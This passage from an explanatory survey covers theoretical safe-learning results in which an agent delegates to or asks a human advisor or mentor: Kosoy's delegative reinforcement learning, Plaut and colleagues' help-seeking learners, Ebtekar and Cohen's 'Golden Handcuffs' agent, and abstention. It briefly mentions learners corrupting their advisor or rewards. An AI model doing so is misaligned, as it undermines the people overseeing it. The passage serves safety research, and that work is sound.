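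The advisor must also know the environment, which is unrealistic. Kosoy partly relaxes this requirement in a second version, where the advisor has only beliefs about the environment and the learner assumes these beliefs are well calibrated. The learner then does nearly as well as the best policy according to her beliefs. If she thinks a berry is probably harmless and worth the risk, the learner will eat it. Kosoy argues that one can't expect much more, because if an action is fatal in one environment and necessary in another, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, no policy can do well in both.

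The theorem also doesn't limit the learner's computing time. The learner has to calculate the probability of its observations and the best achievable value under each hypothesis. In the cryptographic environment, it would have to break the encryption to calculate how likely the demonstrator's choices are for each value of α. The computational problem that prompted the work therefore remains open.

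Even with unlimited computing power, the guarantee can take a long time to become useful. For the three buttons and β(t) = t, Kosoy's proof bounds the average loss over the six hypotheses by about 360/t^(1/3), which falls below 10 percent only when t is nearly 50 billion. The actual loss in such a simple example is far smaller than this bound, which has to hold for every environment that satisfies the assumptions.

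### A weaker advisor and visible rewards

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) requires much less of the advisor. A sane advisor never takes an action that destroys value in the long run, and she takes a nearly optimal action with at least some fixed probability ε. She no longer has to favour the best action, so she could press the idle button 90 percent of the time and the button that gives reward only 10 percent.

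In return, the theorem assumes that the learner sees the rewards and that the environment has finitely many states. The learner uses the advisor to find out which buttons are safe, then tries those buttons and observes their rewards. Because it doesn't have to infer a reward from behaviour, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a safety problem. The result shows that safe exploration needs only a weak advisor, but it does not help a learner that has to find out what she wants.

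The total reward lost over t steps grows in proportion to t^(3/4), compared with t^(2/3) in the best case of the earlier theorem. At t = 100 million, ignoring constant factors, the loss is 1 percent of the total instead of 0.2 percent.

Michael Cohen objected in the comments that one step of the proof discards all states unreachable from the starting state. He suspected that the result therefore covers only environments where every state is reachable from every other. But discarding unreachable states is harmless, since nobody ever visits them, and it does not remove traps, which are reachable states that one can never leave.

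Kosoy did not expect the result to hold in arbitrary environments, and she later constructed a counterexample that resembles a choice between two pension funds, only one of which is good. Each month, a worker pays into one of the funds, and she learns nothing about them until she retires. Her retirement lasts as many months as she contributed, and the share of those months in which she receives a payment equals the share of her contributions that went to the good fund.

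A contribution to the bad fund costs only one later payment, so a sane advisor may choose between the funds by tossing a coin every month. Her choices then don't depend on which fund is good, so the learner gets no information from them before retirement, and afterwards it is too late to change the contributions. A learner that puts a share s of the contributions into fund A gets a share s of the best possible total if A is good and 1 − s if B is good, so it loses at least half in one of the two cases. The earlier theorem requires the advisor to favour the good fund slightly, and the learner can detect this over many months.

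*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an explicit algorithm for environments with finitely many states. At regular intervals, the learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and starts following the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. If not, the learner delegates the action to the advisor.

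The number of delegations grows only in proportion to t^(1/4), so multiplying the time scale t by 10,000 multiplies the number of delegations by ten. But a useful bound on regret can require a very long time scale. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and three actions, the advisor picks the best action at least a tenth of the time, and recoverable mistakes cause little loss. If the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, the bound guarantees a regret below 10 percent only when t reaches about 600 billion, which is 19,000 years at one decision per second. The learner also has to set its parameters in advance for a particular t.

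MIRI's *New paper* (2019) summarises some results that Kosoy left out of the paper. Under further assumptions, the learner also avoids harmful changes to itself and corruption of its advisor or rewards. In another variant, it can prevent catastrophes that the advisor could not prevent alone. All these results concern rewards that the learner can see. Kosoy acknowledges that real corruption comes in degrees and that no advisor avoids all of it. She expects a better theory to allow a low rate of corruption rather than require none.

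### Later work on asking for help

Kosoy's 2019 algorithm assumes a finite number of states, so a learner could in principle ask about each one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows infinitely many situations, because people rarely face exactly the same one twice. Its learner tries to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and can ask a mentor what to do. The chance of avoiding catastrophe overall is the product of the chances at each step, so a learner with a 99.9 percent chance at every step gets through 1,000 steps only 37 percent of the time.

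They first prove that a learner that asks for advice less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never causes one and advice for one situation is assumed to be nearly as good in a similar one. To avoid this result, they also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. Then, as the number of steps grows, both the learner's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for advice go to zero.

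Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee from survival to reward. Their learner predicts what the mentor would do and looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor did that when asked. If even that situation is too different, it asks again. For T steps and situations described by n numbers, the regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as

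T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Without the constants, the learner asks about 32,000 questions in a million steps if n is 1. If n is 10, it asks about 530,000, which is a question on more than half of the steps.

This learner never observes a reward, and its guarantee holds for every reward function that fits the assumptions. This is possible because the guarantee is only that the learner will do nearly as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues therefore don't have to assume that the mentor is rational, but their learner may copy the mentor's bad habits. They also point out that Kosoy's method requires Bayesian calculations that are intractable without strong assumptions, though their own algorithm also takes a lot of computation.

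*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the restrictions on states and proves a result for general environments. The learner's rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that a reward of −L is possible. After a long run of high rewards, it believes it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. Suppose L is 100 and the learner expects a value of 0.9 from its usual behaviour. If it thinks a new scheme has a 99 percent chance of a value of 1 and a 1 percent chance of −100, the scheme's expected value is −0.01, so the learner doesn't try it. If the worst outcome were 0, the expected value would be 0.99 and the learner would try the scheme.

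The learner hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below. It also does so at random moments to find out how well the mentors' strategies work. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that if a short program can recognise an event, the learner's own choices won't trigger that event before a mentor has.

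The random moments become rarer only slowly. Under the schedule in their theorem, with a discount factor of 0.99, these periods still give a mentor control of about 70 percent of steps around the millionth step, 26 percent around the billionth and 4 percent around the trillionth. The learner is also an idealisation that no computer can run exactly.

All of these models share Kosoy's assumption of hidden control, but they differ in what they ask of the advisor and in what they promise:

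| Result | Learner sees rewards | What the advisor must do | The learner approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | no | favour the best action and almost never enter a trap | the best policy |
| Kosoy, with a sane advisor | yes | never enter a trap and sometimes take the best action | the best policy |
| Plaut and colleagues | no | follow a policy from a known, learnable class | the advisor |
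| Ebtekar and Cohen | yes | avoid unsafe actions | the best of several advisors |

Only the theorem in the first row covers a learner that can't observe the reward and still outperforms its advisor. It also makes the strongest assumptions about the advisor's rationality.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) lets the learner abstain from acting when there is nobody to ask. The learner starts with a policy that works in familiar situations and learns only where it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic. If situations arise independently from a fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero, but the bound on regret grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Abstaining can prevent a disaster, but unlike delegating, it gives the learner no new evidence about what anyone wants.
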